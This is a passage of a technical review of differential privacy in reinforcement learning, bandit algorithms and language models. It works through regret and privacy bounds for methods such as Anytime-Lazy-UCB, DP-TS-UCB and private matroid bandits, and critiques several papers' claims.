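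Prakash and colleagues then attacked each trained policy with inverse reinforcement learning and measured how far the reconstructed rewards were from the true ones. The distance did not depend on ε for any method, and for functional noise the graphs were flat. They conclude that the methods fail to protect the reward function.

The flat lines could also mean that the attack was weak. For the deep Q-learning methods, the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 1 at ε = 10 to 94,229 at ε = 0.1. Noise that large should wipe out nearly everything a policy could reveal. If the reconstruction was no worse with that much noise than with none, the attack may have recovered little in either case, or the distance may have poorly measured what it recovered.

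Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, object to the guarantee itself. Reward functions that are close at every state can rank all courses of action in the same order. For example, if the true rewards run from 0 to 10 and a neighbouring function is 10% higher everywhere, the ranking is the same, so hiding which function trained the model protects nothing of interest. They give the example of a ranger whose patrols must not reveal where the animals are. Poachers only need to know where the rewards are high, not their exact values.

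Their alternative makes the program visit some low-reward places on purpose, while keeping its expected reward above a chosen minimum. They compared it with Wang and Hegde's algorithm by the correlation between the true rewards and those an observer recovered, so a lower figure means better privacy:

| Environment | Functional noise | Deception, based on trajectories | Deception, based on places visited |
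|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The better version of their method only slightly outperforms functional noise, and the other does worse than functional noise in all three environments. Their practical objection to functional noise is stronger, because its reward in Four Rooms varied widely across five runs, so a user could not easily tell how much reward would be lost at a given noise level. Deception sets that loss in advance, but it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does.

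### Large language models

In July 2024, Hegde told Amii that "the way that differential privacy was originally conceived doesn't really apply anymore" to large language models. She said these models can memorise and recall their training text, so the attacks and breaches are different.

The definition of differential privacy doesn't depend on the type of attack. If a model is differentially private, prompting it to recite its training text is post-processing, so the prompter learns no more than ε allows. But the notion of a record fits language badly. A person's phone number may appear on their own website, in a club newsletter and in somebody else's email. Protecting any one of those documents doesn't protect the number, and a trainer who collects text from the web has no reliable way to find all the documents about one person.

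Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch with noisy gradients. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, describes it as the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy at the time. Çelebi (2025), in *Google releases VaultGemma 1B with differential privacy*, reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of training text.

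An ε of 2 lets an observer guess correctly up to 88% of the time whether a given sequence was in the training data, so the formal guarantee is fairly weak even for text that occurs once. If the same phone number occurs in five sequences, the bound for all five together is ε = 10, which allows an output to be 22,000 times as likely with them as without them. According to Google's *VaultGemma 1B* model card, the developers also filtered sensitive data out of the training set. This reduces the risk in a way ε does not measure.

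In practice the model seems to leak much less than these bounds allow. In Google's early tests, it did not reproduce training data, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI*. According to the same article, it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Noise also makes training less stable and changes the rules of thumb for how performance grows with scale, according to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025).

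Differential privacy is easier to apply when a company trains an existing model further on its own data. For example, a hospital knows which notes belong to which patient, so it can make the patient the protected unit. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced Google's release of a software library for private training. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a way to use the library during this further training to protect a specific dataset from extraction. Hegde's remark therefore applies more strongly to models trained on the open web than to these narrower uses.

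### Removing a person's data

Hegde also told Amii that she was examining machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Interest in it comes partly from "right to be forgotten" laws. Retraining the model without the data is sure to work, but it is expensive for a large model. She said that differential privacy might help, although such work was in its early stages.

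If a model is differentially private for each person, deleting one person's data and retraining would change the model little. This guarantee weakens as deletion requests accumulate. For example, an ε of 0.1 for each person becomes a bound of ε = 2 for 20 people together. Differential privacy also requires adding noise to protect everyone from the start, whereas unlearning deals only with the people who ask for deletion.

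Unlearning methods that work on a finished model also have problems. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning at the scale of language models an open problem, since existing techniques often require a lot of computation and can damage the rest of the model. Hegde remarked in 2024 that "early stages don't last long", but more than a year later *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still placed the field in its early stages, with basic problems in defining and evaluating success.

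Researchers were still disputing the term "machine unlearning" in 2026. *Position* (2026) argues that they overuse it for language models, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls for separating two ideas that the term conflates. Hegde does not seem to have published on unlearning or on the privacy of language models.

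## Choosing actions repeatedly on private feedback

A stochastic bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single state, so no choice affects the situations that come later. The usual example is a clinical trial. Patients arrive one at a time, the doctor gives each one of several drugs, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Each drug is an arm with an unknown average reward. The doctor never finds out how a patient would have done on another drug.

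Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always picking the best arm. If drug A cures 75% of patients and drug B cures 55%, the gap Δ is 0.2, and giving B to 100 patients means 20 fewer expected recoveries than giving them A. A doctor has to try B often enough to learn that it is worse, and each use of B adds to the regret.

Two common ways to choose between arms are upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms and Thompson sampling. UCB algorithms add a bonus to each arm's average observed reward and pick the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as observations of that arm accumulate. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw.

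After the trial, the hospital publishes which drug each patient received. This list can reveal outcomes, because each choice depends on earlier results. If the first patient gets A, the second gets B and the next fifty all get B, the second patient probably recovered. Hegde and her coauthors protect the rewards of any one round from anyone who sees every choice. They don't hide which drug a patient took, which the list shows.

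### Updating rarely and forgetting

A private algorithm needs a noisy average for each arm, updated as results come in. If it published a new average every round, one patient's outcome could enter up to T averages over T rounds, and the privacy losses would add up. An early method stored partial sums in a tree, so each reward entered only about log T of them, or 20 for a million rounds. Its regret still grew faster than necessary. Touqir Sajed and Or Sheffet fixed this in 2019 with an algorithm that eliminates arms in stages, but T must be set in advance.

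Hu, Huang and Mehta (2021) achieved the same growth rate in *Optimal Algorithms for Private Online Learning in a Stochastic Environment* with Anytime-Lazy-UCB, a UCB algorithm that can run for any length of time. Hegde became an author with the May 2024 revision, which has "Near-Optimal" in its title and adds a Thompson sampling algorithm and new lower bounds.

Anytime-Lazy-UCB works as follows:

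1. It tries each arm once, then collects that arm's next rewards in batches of 2, 4, 8 and so on.
2. When a batch is full, it adds up the rewards, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and divides by the size of the batch.
3. It uses this average until the arm's next batch is full, and discards all the older rewards.

Each reward therefore enters only one noisy sum, and everything the algorithm does with that sum is post-processing. This wastes data, because an arm's average always uses only a quarter to a half of the arm's observations.

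In round t, the algorithm picks the arm with the highest index, which for a batch of n rewards is

noisy average + √(3 ln t / n) + 3 ln t / (εn).

The second term, the exploration term, allows for chance in the rewards, and the third, the privacy term, allows for the privacy noise. At t = 10,000 with n = 1,024, the exploration term is about 0.16, and the privacy term is about 0.03 at ε = 1 and 0.27 at ε = 0.1. The privacy term is about 28 times the scale of the noise, so the chance that the noise exceeds it is about 1/t³, which is small enough to ignore even over a long run.

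### When privacy costs nothing

The regret of Anytime-Lazy-UCB grows at most as the sum of log T / min(Δ, ε) over all the worse arms. The algorithm can rule out an arm once both bonuses fall below roughly the gap Δ. This takes about log T/Δ² observations for the exploration bonus and about log T/(εΔ) for the privacy bonus. Each observation adds Δ to the regret, so these counts correspond to regret of about log T/Δ and log T/ε. When ε exceeds Δ, the first is larger, and privacy does not change the order of growth.

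Azize and Basu (2022), in *When Privacy Meets Partial Information*, proved that this threshold is inherent to the problem, not just to the algorithm. They also used the same batching method to make two UCB algorithms private.

The same order of growth can still hide a noticeable cost. For rewards of 0 or 1, Azize, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy*, give an exact lower limit on regret over long horizons. Privacy is entirely free only if

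ε ≥ ln(μ\*/μ) + ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ\*)),

where μ\* and μ are the average rewards of the best arm and the worse one. For drugs that cure 75% and 55% of patients, this is 0.90, well above the gap of 0.2. At ε = 0.2 the minimum regret is 2.6 times as high as without privacy, and at ε = 0.1 it is 4.9 times as high. If the worse drug cures 70%, an ε of 0.25 is already enough. Telling such similar drugs apart takes so many patients that the noise averages out along the way.

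Hu, Huang and Mehta tested Anytime-Lazy-UCB against Sajed and Sheffet's algorithm on five arms over about 4 million rounds and found the two competitive. They also tested a version that updates after every round and uses all past rewards. It did badly at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 but well at ε = 8 and above, where it needs little noise and using all the rewards helps more.

### Thompson sampling with an optimistic shift

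*Near-optimal Thompson sampling-based algorithms for differentially private stochastic bandits* (Hu and Hegde, 2022) presents two private versions of Thompson sampling. The regret bound of the first, DP-TS, is higher than that of Anytime-Lazy-UCB by a factor of log(log T/(εΔ)), which is about 6.5 for a million rounds with Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The second, Lazy-DP-TS, drops old observations and removes this factor, so its regret grows as slowly as any private algorithm's can.

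Both algorithms make the distributions they sample from more optimistic, because otherwise the noise added for privacy could keep the best option from being tried. Suppose the best drug cures 75% of patients, and its average is computed from 16 patients at ε = 0.1. The noise lowers that average by at least 0.625 about 18% of the time. If the program then sampled from a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 1/√16 = 0.25, its draw for the best drug would beat the other drug's 55% cure rate less than once in twenty rounds. The best drug would get few new patients, so its next batch would fill slowly and the bad average would last.

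Chandak and colleagues use a version with bell curves, in which the shift is explicit. They move each curve's centre up by the privacy term from the UCB index before drawing from the curve. In the example, the shift at t = 10,000 is about 17, far more than any reward, so the program soon tries the drug again. The shift shrinks as 1/n and becomes negligible once the arm has enough data.

### Choosing several items at once

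A film service usually recommends several films together and wants them to be varied. Chandak and colleagues model this with a matroid, which is a set of items together with a rule about which subsets count as independent. The rule must satisfy three conditions:

- The empty set is independent.
- Any part of an independent set is independent.
- If one independent set has one more item than another, some item in the larger set can join the smaller one without breaking independence.

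A basis is an independent set that would stop being independent if any other item were added, and all bases have the same number of items, K. For example, if a set of films is independent when no two share a main genre, a basis has one film from every genre.

In a matroid, a greedy algorithm finds the best basis by going through the items from best to worst and taking each one that keeps the set independent. One of the paper's experiments uses seven vectors as items and defines independence as linear independence. The greedy algorithm takes (1,0,0), which has an average reward of 0.80, and then (0,1,0), with 0.75. It skips (0,0,0), with 0.70, because no independent set can contain the zero vector. It then takes (0,0,1), with 0.60, for a total of 2.15.

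The private algorithms make this greedy choice using noisy UCB indices (DPUCB-MAT) or shifted Thompson samples (DPTS-MAT). With L items and n rounds, the regret bound has a term L ln n/Δ and a privacy term L·K·min(K, ln n)·ln n/ε. The factor K comes from splitting ε over the K rewards of each round. The factor min(K, ln n) appears to come from the proof, which divides the problem into K ordinary bandits and may count the same regret from privacy several times.

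DPUCB-MAT approached the best possible return within 10,000 rounds on the seven vectors at ε = 2, much like the algorithm without privacy. It did worse at ε = 0.0001, as expected. Chandak and colleagues then ran it on the 100 most-rated films in a MovieLens dataset, using the films' genres as vectors. After 20,000 rounds at ε = 2, its recommendations included eight films from the best basis.

Two of those eight were *Star Wars* films that share three genres. Chandak and colleagues write that linear independence keeps films with similar genres out of the same set. But it only excludes a film whose genre vector is a linear combination of the others, so a near-duplicate that differs by a single genre can still be included.

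Tao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Matroid Bandits for Online Network Topology Optimization*, apply the same model to communication networks. The items are links, a set is independent if it contains no loop, and a basis is a tree that connects the whole network. They add a local version, in which users send noisy measurements, with a regret bound that grows as K²/ε² times log T/Δ.

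Tao and colleagues' central algorithm updates every round and keeps all past rewards, yet they state the same order of regret for it as for DPUCB-MAT. This claim is doubtful because the problem is an ordinary bandit when K = 1, and Hu, Huang and Mehta could prove only a weaker regret bound for that kind of algorithm. The index that Tao and colleagues use also contains an extra logarithm that is missing from their regret bound.

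### Privacy from randomness that is already there

All these algorithms add noise before exploring. But Thompson sampling already makes random draws, so it may protect rewards without added noise. In 2024, Ou and colleagues proved that ordinary Thompson sampling with Gaussian distributions satisfies Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) with η = √(0.5T).

A draw from a bell curve centred on an arm's average is the average plus Gaussian noise. With n observations, changing one reward shifts the average by at most 1/n, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so each draw has η = 1/√n. The program draws for every arm in every round, even for arms it has not picked in a long time. An arm with only two observations would add 0.5 to the total η² each round, so η would reach √(0.5T) after T rounds, or about 707 after a million.

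The 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues reduces this loss with an algorithm called DP-TS-UCB. It starts from the fact that an arm's distribution doesn't change between updates, so there is little point in drawing from it again and again. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the balance between privacy and regret:

1. The program tries each arm once. It also computes a cap φ = 4.13 · T^((1−α)/2) · (ln T)^((3−α)/2) on the number of fresh draws.
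2. In each round, every arm that is still under its cap draws a new value from a bell curve centred on its average, with variance (ln T)^α/n.
3. An arm that has reached its cap reuses the highest value it has drawn since its last update.
4. The program picks the arm with the highest value. It updates averages in doubling batches and forgets older rewards, as in Anytime-Lazy-UCB, and each update resets the arm's cap.

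For a million rounds, the cap is about 212,000 draws at α = 0 and 57 at α = 1. Hu and colleagues prove that the highest of φ draws is above the arm's true average with probability 1 − O(1/T). The highest draw therefore works like an upper confidence bound, which keeps the program from giving up on a good arm too early. With 1,024 observations, it is typically about 0.14 above the arm's average at α = 0 and 0.27 at α = 1.

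Reusing a value is post-processing, so only the fresh draws lose privacy. The theorem gives η = √(8.27 · T^((1−α)/2) · (ln T)^(1.5(1−α))). The paper summarises this at α = 0 as growth of order T^0.25, which is about 32 for a million rounds if constants and logarithms are dropped. With them, η is 651, hardly better than 707:

| Algorithm | η for a million rounds | Growth of regret per arm |
|---|---|---|
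| Unmodified Thompson sampling | 707 | log T/Δ |
| DP-TS-UCB, α = 0 | 651 | log T/Δ |
| DP-TS-UCB, α = 0.5 | 43 | (log T)^1.5/Δ |
| DP-TS-UCB, α = 1 | 2.9 | (log T)²/Δ |

Even an η of 32 would guarantee very little protection. An observer distinguishing two bell curves 32 standard deviations apart would guess wrong less than once in 10^57 tries. This is a bound on the observer's accuracy, and a real observer may do much worse.

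At α = 1, η no longer grows with T, but the regret bound is higher by a factor of ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. The draws have 14 times the variance, so the program needs about 14 times as many observations to rule out an arm. The protection is still modest, because an observer can guess correctly up to 92% of the time when η is 2.9. At δ = 10⁻⁶, that η corresponds to an ε of about 17.

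By comparison, Lazy-DP-TS at ε = 1 limits the observer to 73%, and its regret grows only as log T/Δ when the gap is below 1. By these bounds, the older algorithm is better on both privacy and regret.

The bound for DP-TS-UCB is too pessimistic for most patients, however, because it assumes the worst case, where a reward is the only one in its average. A reward in a batch of 1,024 changes the average far less, and the same calculation gives an η 32 times smaller, or about 0.09 at α = 1. The weak guarantee applies mainly to the first few patients on each drug. The proof also counts reusing values as a second loss of privacy, although this is post-processing and loses no more privacy. Without this double counting, every η would be √2 times smaller.

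Hu and colleagues tested DP-TS-UCB on five arms with average rewards from 0.15 to 0.95, over a million rounds. They compared it with Ou and colleagues' modified version of Thompson sampling, which tries each arm several times at the start and widens the bell curves. With the same η, the modified method had slightly lower regret at α = 0, but DP-TS-UCB had much lower regret at α = 1.

In another test, they gave both methods the same theoretical regret bound and reported that DP-TS-UCB had lower regret and better privacy. By the paper's own formulas, the privacy claim fails at α = 0, where η is 447 for the modified method and 651 for DP-TS-UCB. DP-TS-UCB is more private from α = 0.25 upwards.

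Unlike Anytime-Lazy-UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling, DP-TS-UCB also requires T in advance, because the cap depends on it. A hospital that extended its trial would have to restart the algorithm or accept that the theorems no longer apply. Hu and colleagues conjecture that this requirement is part of the trade-off for better privacy. They propose a cap that depends on the largest gap between arms, if that gap is known.

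### Is forgetting necessary?

Hu, Huang and Mehta conjectured that no algorithm can be optimal if it both updates every round and uses all past rewards. Azize and colleagues showed that discarding past rewards, at least, is unnecessary. Their algorithms, DP-KLUCB and DP-IMED, still work in growing batches, but they add each new noisy sum to the earlier ones. This is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, although the noise from every batch accumulates.

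Suppose an arm has 1,023 observations in ten batches, each twice the size of the one before, and half its patients recover. At ε = 1, the standard error of the average is 0.016 if the program keeps every batch and 0.022 if it keeps only the last 512 observations. At ε = 0.1, the errors are 0.046 and 0.035, so forgetting is better, because the noise from ten draws outweighs the benefit of the additional data. As observations accumulate, keeping everything eventually becomes more accurate at any ε, since the number of noise draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients.

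Azize and colleagues prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the regret of both algorithms can be made arbitrarily close to their lower limit over long horizons. In tests with five arms over a million rounds, both had lower regret than Lazy-DP-TS and two other private algorithms in every setting, by up to a factor of ten. Azize and colleagues attribute this to the additional data and a smaller exploration bonus. They say their results refute the 2021 conjecture, but their algorithms still update rarely, so the conjecture as Hu, Huang and Mehta worded it remains open.

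*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) also uses each batch only once, but in a harder problem, contextual bandits, where the learner sees information about each user before choosing. Its privacy guarantee covers that information as well as the rewards, but it assumes that the choices stay secret and that only the fitted models and decision rules become public.

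### Seeing every outcome

In the full-information version of the problem, the learner sees what every option would have earned, as when someone picks one of K forecasters each day and later sees how all of them did. The learner doesn't have to explore, so regret need not grow with T. Privacy is harder to protect, because one day's results affect all K averages.

In their 2021 paper, Hu, Huang and Mehta claimed regret of order log K/Δ + log K/ε for this problem, where Δ is now the gap between the best and second-best options. The 2024 revision, with Hegde, claims a weaker bound, with an extra factor of log T in the privacy term. Hu and Mehta then posed the remaining gap as an open problem. In *New Rates in Stochastic Decision-Theoretic Online Learning under Differential Privacy*, Wu and Wang (2025) removed the dependence on T, but their privacy term has log² K instead of log K.

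Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *Optimal Gap-Dependent Regret for Private Stochastic Decision-Theoretic Online Learning*, solved the problem and proved that the rate claimed in 2021 is achievable. Their algorithm keeps one option for a block of rounds, with each block twice as long as the one before. At the end of a block, it picks a random point in the block's second half and totals each option's losses up to that point. It then draws the next option at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as these totals rise.

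The theorem has a constant of 1,000, which Cesari and Colomboni did not try to reduce. With ten options, a gap of 0.1 and ε = 1, the theorem limits regret to about 25,000. Regret can't exceed 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative for runs of fewer than about 25,000 rounds.
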